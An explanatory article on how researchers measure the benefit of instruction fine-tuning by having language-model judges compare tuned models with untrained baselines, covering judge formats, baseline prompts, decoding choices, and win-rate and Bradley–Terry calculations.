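# Measuring the gains of instruction fine-tuning with language-model judges and untrained baselines

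## What is being compared, and what does the judge do?

Instruction fine-tuning is a stage of training that turns a text-continuing language model into one that answers requests. Since 2023, a common way to measure how much it helps has been to have a second language model, the judge, compare answers from the model before and after tuning and return a verdict on which are better. The method is fast and inexpensive, but interpreting its numbers requires knowing how the two models were produced and exactly what the judge receives and returns.

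### From continuing text to answering

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has had no deliberate training in answering requests. However, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining.

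Instruction fine-tuning continues the training on pairs, each an instruction with a good response. Write x for an instruction and y for its response, and number the pairs from 1 to n. The loss that Hewitt and colleagues minimise is then

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here θ represents the model's parameters, and the term after the logarithm is the probability the model gives the whole response, given the instruction. The negative logarithm is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Minimising the average therefore makes the written responses more likely. Because the model produces text one token at a time, the logarithm for a response is a sum over its tokens. Training is therefore still next-token prediction, but on different text, and in this formula only the response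 counts towards the loss. Some developers count the instruction as well. Manning's *Finetuning to Follow Instructions*, a textbook chapter, leaves the choice open and calls the research on it mixed. Developers also wrap each pair in fixed markers that show where the request ends and the answer begins.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the company's GPT-3, and showed how both models responded to the instruction "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind: explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see. GPT-3's response was a plausible continuation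 of the text, because on a web page the instruction could easily belong to a list of similar exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

InstructGPT's training went beyond instruction fine-tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding the kind of answer that people had ranked highly. The sample shows the effect of both steps together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of instruction fine-tuning. Many later comparisons between a base model and a finished chatbot have the same problem.

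OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If that is right, a test of knowledge will show little of the change. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found this pattern when they compared LLaMA, a base model from Meta, with Vicuna, the chatbot they had made from it. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 conversations raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 35.2 to 37.3. The same training raised its score on open-ended questions, judged by GPT-4, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10.

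### How judges came into use

A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it cannot check an account of the moon landing this way, because many good accounts exist and they may have few words in common. BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, fail for the same reason, and Zheng and colleagues dismiss them for open-ended questions.

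The judges can be people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But human judges are slower and more expensive than language models. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a judging tool from 2023, a thousand comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours with human judges, but cost roughly $14 and take about 24 minutes with its GPT-4 judge.

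LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the post that introduced the model on 30 March 2023, already compared performance before and after fine-tuning. LMSYS, a group of mostly academic researchers, had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories and collected answers from five systems. They then put Vicuna's answer and a rival's in a single prompt, and GPT-4 scored each out of 10. Over the 80 questions, the base LLaMA-13B scored a total of 513 points and Vicuna-13B 694. The post calls the exercise "fun and non-scientific", which was fair, since LMSYS had not yet systematically checked GPT-4's scores against human scores.

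Zheng and colleagues provided the check in June with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, written by hand this time, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Vicuna-13B 6.39.

AlpacaEval grew out of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which measured a model by how often a judge preferred its output to a fixed reference model's. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, and its first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference. A later version, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-eval*, made GPT-4 Turbo the default judge. Since text-davinci-003 was already a tuned model, the standard AlpacaEval score does not compare a model with its own untuned version.

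These judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models, including the base LLaMA-13B. On the first question of each pair, when GPT-4 and a person both named a winner, they named the same one 85% of the time. Two people did so 81% of the time. These well-known figures leave out a little over a third of the comparisons, in which at least one side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, where guessing would give 33%. *AlpacaEval* instead measured agreement with the majority view of several crowdworkers on about 650 instructions. Its GPT-4 judge matched the majority 69.2% of the time, and a single crowdworker matched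 it 65.7% of the time.

These results concern the GPT-4 and chatbots of 2023, but one pattern should hold for later models. Excluding ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. A base model that answers a request with more requests is therefore easy for any judge to assess, but one that has begun to answer properly is harder.

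### What the judge sees and what it returns

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt. Researchers have settled on three ways of using one, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

In pointwise judging, a script fills a template with the question and a single answer. Zheng and colleagues' template instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and end with a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. The base model's answer goes through the same template in a separate call, so the judge never sees both answers together. The answers are then compared by subtracting one rating from the other.

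Many researchers now break the single score into a checklist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement in which each question has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, writes a critique, and returns true or false. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total of the positive weights. Small choices matter here. When the judge gave its verdict first and its critique second, accuracy was highest in five of eight settings, which goes against the older habit of asking for the explanation first. (The standard for accuracy was a majority vote of three stronger models, so people played no part in it.)

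Raw scores out of 10 have no fixed meaning. With GPT-4 as judge, LLaMA-13B averaged 6.4 in the Vicuna post of March 2023 but 2.6 three months later on MT-Bench, which used different questions and a different format. Zheng and colleagues also warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

Pairwise judging puts the question and both answers into one prompt, with the answers given neutral labels such as A and B. The judge returns A, B or a tie, usually with a short explanation. Judges can favour an answer because of its position alone, so Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts matched. *AlpacaEval* randomises the order instead, which requires fewer judgements.

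A judge detects more differences when it chooses between two answers directly than when it scores each one separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Separate scores from 0 to 100 tied in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for direct choice, because the judge used only about 20 of the available values. When the judge picked a winner, it matched the reference label 75.2% of the time with separate scores and 81.1% with direct choice. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when an answer uses a user's history appropriately, found a similar pattern on 403 pairs. Scores from 1 to 5 ranked the better answer higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and ranked it lower in only 1.1%. Direct choice was right in 89.0% of pairs.

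It is less clear how much this matters for measuring instruction fine-tuning. Neither study compared a base model with its own tuned version, where the gap is often wide enough to show up on a coarse scale. Landesberg also grants that overall scores can still be useful for comparing models across many prompts. The ties should matter most when the baseline is good.

The remaining format, joint scoring, combines features of the other two. The judge sees the question and all the answers at once, as in a pairwise comparison, but returns a number for each answer. The Vicuna team used this format with two answers per call. When there are many answers, joint scoring takes far fewer calls than comparing every pair. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), a paper on engineering design, a judge assessed 15 items in one call, while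 comparing every pair took 105 calls. The two rankings agreed with the reference ranking about equally well.

An answer's joint score depends at least partly on the other answer in the call. In the Vicuna post, Vicuna's total over the 80 questions was 704 when its answers were judged beside those of Alpaca, a weaker chatbot, and 638 when they were judged beside ChatGPT's. It therefore makes sense to subtract two scores from the same call, but not to compare scores from different calls.

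Any of these prompts can also include a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for factual tasks where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. A reference can help even when the judge is able to answer the question itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and put its solution in the judging prompt as the reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

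Since 2023, the judge models have changed more than the procedure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (January 2026) used GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B as judges, with the 2023 Vicuna prompt and 298 instructions that included the 80 Vicuna questions. Each call contained a question and two answers in shuffled order, and asked for two scores from 1 to 10 on the first line, followed by an explanation. Five people checked a sample. On 100 prompts for one of the two datasets, they preferred the new method 44 times and the alternative 37 times, with 19 ties. Like the judges, they favored the new method overall, but only by a small margin.

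### The quantity sought

Yuan and colleagues compared two tuned models, one trained on a selected part of the data and one on all of it. This comparison is sensible, but it does not show what the tuning itself did. Neither does an MT-Bench score, which measures a single model, or a standard AlpacaEval figure, which compares a model with an outside reference.

The judged gain is the difference that fine-tuning makes to the judge's verdicts when everything else stays fixed. Measuring it requires an untrained baseline, which is the same model with all of its pretraining but without the fine-tuning under test. Both versions answer the same instructions, with the same length limit and the same method of picking tokens, and the same judge evaluates both sets of answers using the same template. The prompt is harder to control for because it can change the result. When Ouyang and colleagues put a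 few worked examples before GPT-3's instructions, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%, though neither model had changed.

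## What should count as the untrained baseline?

Giving the base model a few worked examples can take 14 points off InstructGPT's win rate, so a baseline should be defined by the text the model continues and where the continuation ends, as well as by the model. The choice of text and stopping point can change the measured gain more than the fine-tuning does.

### The candidates

The simplest baseline is the base model prompted with only the instruction. The gain over this baseline includes everything that tuning changes, from whether the model answers at all to how good the answer is. This baseline suits someone who wants to know what a user would notice if the tuned model replaced the base model, but it cannot separate the gain from better answers from the gain from answering at all.

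Hewitt and colleagues put the tuned model's chat template around the instruction for both models, so the inputs are identical and only the parameters differ. But the tuned model has learned from many examples what the template's markers mean, and the base model may never have been trained on them. In that case, part of the gain comes from the tuned model's familiarity with the format.

A transcript-style prompt describes a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and breaks off where the assistant's reply should begin. A reply is the likely continuation, so a good text predictor should produce one. Adding worked examples to the prompt also shows the model the length and style of a good answer. The gain over either baseline is what tuning adds beyond a prompt that anyone can write, so these are the baselines to beat if the question is whether the training was worth doing. Chandak,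 Goel and Prabhu similarly argued in 2025 that a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning should at least outperform the original model with a few examples in its prompt.

The last candidate is a floor, the score of a reply that ignores the instruction. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A judge has no known chance level, and some constant replies do surprisingly well, so a researcher has to measure the floor. The researcher can give the judge the same polite sentence for every instruction, or a good answer to a different, randomly chosen instruction. The second method shows how much credit the judge gives for fluent writing alone.

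### A transcript prompt on five base models

Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, tried a transcript prompt on base models. Thomas had used this kind of prompt before and remembered it working on OpenAI's later models. The prompt introduces a conversation between a user and a very intelligent bot that always replies usefully. The user asks for a synonym for "bright", and the text ends after the bot's label.

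All four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 base model, failed. The smallest alternated the two speakers' labels with nothing after them. The next wrote that "bright" is a synonym for "bright". The third produced a face made of Unicode characters and then repeated the question, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, filled every turn with question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer Alibaba model with fewer than half as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, answered "Brightness is a synonym for illumination" and then explained what illumination is. Thomas thought this "not half-bad", though "brightness" is a noun and so can't be a synonym for "bright".

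This is a tiny test, with one greedy continuation per model and no judge. Its most useful result is Thomas's conclusion that text-davinci-003, the first OpenAI model to handle the prompt, had already had some instruction tuning. On that reading, the earlier success came from a tuned model coping with an unfamiliar format, though it had looked like a base model responding to a clever prompt. Thomas guesses that training data made the difference for Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, perhaps including many transcripts, while GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

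### Where the answer ends

After answering, Qwen3 wrote a new user turn that asked nearly the same question, then repeated its reply word for word.

The untrained baseline's score can depend on where the script cuts off its output. If the script stops at the next "User:" label, the judge might get a single sentence that is wrong but on topic. If it passes on everything up to the token limit, the judge might get that sentence, a question the user never asked, and the same sentence again. Although the model and prompt are identical in both cases, a judge told to consider relevance could reasonably score the second output lower. A tuned model would usually score the same under both settings because it ends its own turn.

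*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25* (2025), which Thomas posted the next day, explains how a tuned model learns to stop. To train on several pairs at once, the script pads the shorter ones with copies of the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text. The script keeps the first copy after each response as a training target and masks the others, so the loss ignores them. The model therefore learns to end the text immediately after the response. Pretraining uses such a token too, but normally at the end of a whole document, and a transcript rarely ends after one reply.

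A model's ability to end its response can account for a large part of its win rate. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted a base model with hand-written rules, one of which made the response steadily more likely to end as it went on. Without that rule, the model's win rate against a tuned model fell from 24.4% to 10.4%. Users benefit from a model that stops, so stopping belongs in a measure of overall usefulness. To measure whether tuning improved the content of the answers, however, evaluators should trim the base model's output where it first starts a new turn. Reporting both figures requires little more than a second round of judging.

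Token limits cause the opposite problem. Qwen3's first sentence has 23 words plus punctuation, so it would not have fitted into the 23 tokens that Thomas allowed the GPT-2 models. A tight limit could also make a tuned model lose points for having learned to explain its work. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) found that Dream-7B often used up its 256 tokens on school mathematics problems before reaching a final answer, and they added an instruction to reason briefly. In another experiment they raised the limit to 512 because fine-tuning had made responses longer.

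### Markers that the base model has never met

A chat template can harm a base model's output more than a missing stop rule can. Qin and colleagues also tested Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. In the base version, the two markers that open and close a turn have embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) that are all zeros, because the developers train them only at the instruction stage. The base model therefore has no signal for where the user's turn ends, and it repeatedly writes out the role labels as plain text.

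Qin and colleagues measured the following scores, in percent. Programs checked the answers, so no judge affects them.

| Test | Base model, bare prompt | Base model, chat template | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 77.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
| MBPP (code) | 82.0 | 13.2 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 64.7 | 78.2 | 93.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 59.8 | 89.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 28.2 | 21.5 | 69.8 |

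Tuning raises the HumanEval score by 68.9 points if the baseline uses the template, but lowers it by 3.6 points if the baseline uses the bare prompt. Qin and colleagues used the bare prompt for their main results, arguing that the template baseline "would inflate the gains we report". That is true for code, but in mathematics the template raised the base model's scores, so the bare prompt makes the gain look larger.

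More ordinary models have the same problem. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a 2026 paper on model internals, reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The comparison therefore used bare prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the tuned one, and the paper acknowledges that this mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template.

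Even a template that the base model can handle may be a poor choice. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, the same 500 problems in four ways, with the same decoding and token limit. It solved 69.0% with no template, 61.6% after four worked examples, 50.6% with Qwen's own chat template, and none with a template from the developer DeepSeek that asks for reasoning and answer in separate tags. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question when they had a suitable template.

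The 18.4-point difference between Qwen's template and no template is large compared with the gains researchers report from training. *Spurious Rewards*, for example, reported a gain of 21.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same test after training with random rewards. Chandak and colleagues examined that paper and six other popular papers on reinforcement learning, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developers or standard evaluations had. In several cases the trained model did worse than a properly measured baseline. The researchers list the likely causes as wrong formats, poor extraction of answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures, unequal token limits and a lack of examples. These problems all apply to instruction fine-tuning too, although the seven papers did not study it.

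There are two published ways of choosing among prompts. *CaLLM*, a 2026 paper on continual training, tried its untrained baseline with two templates, which scored 0.31 and 0.21 on one group of tasks and nearly the same on the other. It kept the higher-scoring template as the more conservative comparison. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on French and English models, gives every model its better score on each task, with or without a chat template. Both rules protect the baseline from an artificially low score. But taking the higher of two noisy scores pushes the result up, especially for a model whose scores vary more. It is safer to choose each model's prompt on separate questions and then use that prompt for the test.

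### How the model picks its tokens

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues used greedy decoding because it shows whether following the instruction is the model's most likely behaviour. Greedy decoding can also get a weak model stuck repeating the same text. Sampling may break the repetition, but the result varies from run to run.

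Unequal decoding can make tuning appear harmful. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 20 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On GSM8K without worked examples, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% and the tuned version 58.2%. But the base model's attempts varied because each began with a different first token, while the tuned model sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so close to greedy decoding that many of its 20 attempts were probably near-copies. The tuned model also had to return its answer in JSON, whereas a second language model extracted the base model's answers from free text.

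Munjal and colleagues' 32.7-point gap fell to 3.9 points with eight worked examples. They left a test with identical sampling to future work, so the larger gap may mostly reflect the difference between two ways of running a model and doesn't measure how much tuning lowered performance.

### Is a base model still untrained?

The word "untrained" is also inaccurate for many recent base models, because they have already learned from instructions and answers. Developers now often add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses less text, selected more carefully. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full recipe for the mid-training stage used to make Olmo 3 Base. Of the stage's 100 billion tokens, 5.0% come from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, and 1.1% from the instruction data of an earlier project, Tulu 3. The mix also contains reasoning traces from other models.

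Reports from 2026 describe the same practice. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) includes mid-training on a large collection of instructions and responses, with the stated aim of improving instruction following. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts its mid-training data into the project's own chat template, so the model has already learned the template's markers before fine-tuning begins. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes instruction data in the pretraining mixture, then mid-trains on a further 100 billion tokens of instruction–response pairs with the loss on the response alone, which is effectively instruction fine-tuning. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns the pretraining documents themselves into instructions and answers, which leaves no earlier stage to use as a baseline.

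Even a small share of instruction data can have a large effect. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a controlled test in which two training runs continued from the same checkpoint, one on natural text and the other with 7% instruction data added. The added data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by about 7 points.

Often, though, outsiders can only guess what a base model was pretrained on. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on questions and answers joined into continuous text, because its base models answered every question without a template. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes these models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data.

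### Giving every model the same training

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much "training on the test task" affects comparisons between base models. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding instruction data or question-and-answer templates to pretraining. This is different from leaking the test questions, and they do not treat it as cheating.

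They collected 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, all classed as "pretrained" on a public leaderboard and with no mention of fine-tuning in their technical reports. They then divided them at November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices. To compare newer and older models with equal computing budgets, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

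Here A is the model's accuracy and C is the computation used in pretraining. Accuracy stays at the chance level r until log C passes a threshold, c_e, and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The quantity of interest, θ, is the advantage of newer models at equal computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data before testing them. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved far more than the newer ones, some of them from chance level.

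Comparing old and new models can't by itself prove what caused the gap between them, since the two groups differ in many ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data, which gave the copies a similar advantage over the originals. They then removed the advantage by fine-tuning both groups further. They also changed the format of two other tests. Newer models had no significant advantage when a program scored each possible answer by its probability, but they had a large one when the same questions listed the options and asked for a choice. This suggests that newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, and makes memorised test questions an unlikely explanation.

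Equal training requires substantial fine-tuning, and suitable data may be expensive or unavailable. It shows which base model is the better starting point, but it can't provide the untrained baseline needed to measure the judged gain, because it deliberately trains every model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of a base model for coding by giving each an identical fine-tuning run, because direct measurements on the base models did not reliably predict the results after fine-tuning.

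The same fine-tuning can produce a smaller judged gain in a model that has already trained on similar data. A small gain on a 2026 base model may mean only that its developers moved instruction training to an earlier stage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this effect on exam accuracy, so its size could differ for a judge's verdicts. Where possible, researchers can use a checkpoint from before mid-training as the baseline, or a model whose training data is public. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B-Feb2024 because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into pretraining. Otherwise, the gain is only what fine-tuning added to a model with an unknown amount of earlier instruction training.

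### What to state

For another researcher to reproduce the baseline, a report needs to give:

- the exact checkpoint, and what its developers have disclosed about instruction data in earlier stages;
- the complete prompt for each model, including any system message, worked examples and template markers, and how the researcher chose it;
- the decoding method, temperature and random seed, with the number of attempts and the rule for combining them;
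- the token limit, and how many of each model's outputs reached it;
- the stop tokens and labels, and any trimming or extraction before the judge receives the answer;
- the share of the base model's outputs that answer the request at all, which Liu and colleagues measured by having GPT-4o-mini sort answers from continuations;
- the outputs themselves, which Chandak and colleagues ask authors to publish together with the trained models.

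## How are verdicts turned into a gain?

The judge gives one or more verdicts for each prompt. Researchers reduce these verdicts to a single gain in three common ways, which can give very different numbers for the same two models.

### Scores, direct wins and wins against an anchor

If the judge scores each answer separately, the gain is the difference in mean score. Write T for the tuned model, B for the untrained baseline, and s for the score an answer receives on prompt i. Over n prompts, the gain is

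$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{T} - s_i^{B}\right)$$

For Vicuna-13B and its base model LLaMA-13B, which averaged 6.39 and 2.61 on MT-Bench in 2023, D is 3.78 points out of 10.

If the judge compares the two answers with each other, the result is a direct win rate:

$$W_{TB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Each verdict v counts as 1 when the tuned model wins, ½ for a tie and 0 when the baseline wins, so an average of 50% means no gain. Some tools use a probability instead of these three values. The second version of *AlpacaEval*, for example, uses the probabilities that the judge model assigned to its possible replies, so an uncertain verdict might count as 0.6 of a win.

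Mean scores and win rates can rank the same results differently. If the tuned model scores 6 and the baseline 5 on every prompt, the mean gain is 1 point and the win rate is 100%. If the tuned model scores 9 against 1 on half the prompts and the two tie on the rest, the mean gain is 4 points and the win rate is 75%, counting each tie as half a win. A win rate measures how often the tuned model is better, while a mean score also reflects by how much, but on a scale specific to one judge and one template.

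The remaining method uses an anchor, a third model that both systems face separately. The gain is the difference between their win rates:

$$G_A = W_{TA} - W_{BA}$$

Leaderboards use anchors so that each new model needs only one set of comparisons. But a win rate depends heavily on the opponent. On the original *AlpacaEval* leaderboard, Vicuna-13B won 70.4% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. On the later leaderboard, where the anchor is GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate is 6.7% (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*). The judge changed too, so the anchor may not explain the whole drop.

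### From win rates to a gap in strength

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, offers a way to take the anchor's strength out of the result. It gives each model a single number, its strength θ, and sets the probability that model i beats model j to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. Solving for the gap in strength gives the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the win rate divided by the loss rate:

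$$\theta_i - \theta_j = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

To compare the tuned model with the baseline, compute each one's gap to the anchor and subtract. The anchor's strength cancels:

$$\theta_T - \theta_B = \ln\frac{W_{TA}}{1-W_{TA}} - \ln\frac{W_{BA}}{1-W_{BA}}$$

Putting this gap back into the first formula gives an implied direct win rate, the share of comparisons the tuned model should win against the baseline. Elo ratings express the same idea on a scale where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

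Suppose the tuned model wins 60% of its comparisons with an anchor and the base model wins 5%. The tuned model's odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and the base model's are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The ratio of these odds is 28.5, so the tuned model should beat the base model 28.5 times for each loss, a win rate of about 97%. Now suppose the same two models face a stronger anchor and win 12% and 1%.

| Anchor | Tuned model wins | Base model wins | Gap in points | Gap in strength | Implied direct win rate |
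|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% | 5% | 55 | 3.35 | 97% |
| Strong | 12% | 1% | 11 | 2.60 | 93% |

The gap in points shrinks by four fifths, while the implied direct win rate barely changes. This happens because a fixed difference in strength produces a smaller gap when win rates are near 0% or 100%. For a strength difference of 3.35, the gap is largest, at 68 points, when the anchor's strength is exactly halfway between the two models' and they win 84% and 16% of the time against it. The gap falls towards zero as the anchor becomes much stronger or much weaker than both models. A gain of "55 points" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the anchor.

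The strength gap also has a weakness, because it can depend on a handful of verdicts. If the base model had won 0.5% of its comparisons with the strong anchor instead of 1%, a difference of about four wins on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the implied rate would have been about 96%.

Published figures from 2023 show the same sensitivity. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists MT-Bench scores, and a fuller copy of its table on Hugging Face (2023) adds MT-Bench win rates and includes the base model LLaMA-13B. The win rates are apparently against GPT-3.5-turbo, since it is the only model without a win rate. LLaMA-13B won 1.88% and Vicuna-13B won 20.63%. The gap is 19 points, and the two rates imply that Vicuna-13B would win 93% of direct comparisons with LLaMA-13B. But 1.88% is only 3 wins in 160, and the implied rate would be 95% with two wins or 91% with four.

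The two models' Elo ratings, 826 and 1061, imply that Vicuna would win only 79% of the time. Those ratings come from people's votes on different prompts, so the two win rates need not agree. The treatment of ties may also matter. Every MT-Bench win rate in the table equals a whole number of wins out of 160, which suggests that ties counted as zero.

### When the formula misleads

Bradley–Terry assumes that the gap between two models is the same on every prompt, but in practice it varies. Suppose that 10% of prompts are so easy that every pair of models ties, and that the base model loses to every other model on the remaining 90%. The base model then scores 5% against any anchor, all of it from ties, and the tuned model scores 95% against it directly. If the tuned model scores 60% against a moderate anchor, the formula estimates that direct score as 97%, which is close. If the tuned model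 scores 12% against a strong anchor, the estimate is 72%. This error occurs even though the judge makes no mistakes, because the formula uses the 5% as a measure of the base model's strength when it only reflects how many prompts are easy. A strong anchor makes the error worse because much of the tuned model's score then comes from easy prompts too.

If the baseline never wins, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite and unique set of best-fitting strengths. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition, which Ford proposed in 1957, for such a set to exist. If an arrow runs from each model to every model it has beaten at least once, the arrows must provide a path from any model to any other. No arrow leaves a model that has never won, so the condition fails. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021)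 describes the opposite case, in which one competitor wins every comparison and its best-fitting strength is infinite.

Adding half a win to each side makes the strength gap finite, but the gap then depends on the number of comparisons. It is 5.8 if the baseline loses all 160 comparisons and 7.4 if it loses all 805. Using the judge's probabilities instead of whole wins also keeps the gap finite, because the probabilities are rarely exactly zero. The gap then depends on how confident the judge is in verdicts that all favour the same side.

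Strength gaps from different judges are not directly comparable either. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) multiplies the gap by a sensitivity factor γ for each judge k:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The ordinary model sets γ to 1 for every judge. A judge with a γ near zero picks winners almost at random, while one with a large γ almost always picks the higher-scoring model, even when the difference is modest. With the gap of 3.35 from the worked example, a judge with a γ of 1 would give the tuned model 97% of the wins, and a judge with a γ of 0.5 would give it 84%. If the judged gain rises after a change of judge, the rise may therefore be due entirely to the judge.

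### Verdicts that run in circles

Comparing two models through a third also requires the judge's preferences to be transitive. If the judge prefers A's answer to B's, and B's to C's, it should prefer A's to C's. If it prefers C's to A's, no set of strengths for the three models can reproduce the verdicts.

Xu and colleagues tested this in February 2025 with 20 tuned models, the AlpacaEval instructions, and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They chose four trios of models with wide or narrow gaps between them and counted the instructions on which the three verdicts were inconsistent.

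| Gaps in the trio, from strongest to weakest | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wide | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Wide, narrow | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Narrow, wide | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Narrow, narrow | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo, inconsistency was most common when all three models were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on about a fifth of the instructions, whatever the gaps. Xu and colleagues also counted patterns with ties as inconsistent, such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C, and these made up most of the cases. In the columns without ties, where they dropped the tie band, essentially only full circles remained, and these never exceeded 3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly followed the position of the answers, so its verdicts in the two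 orders often cancelled out and left a near-tie.

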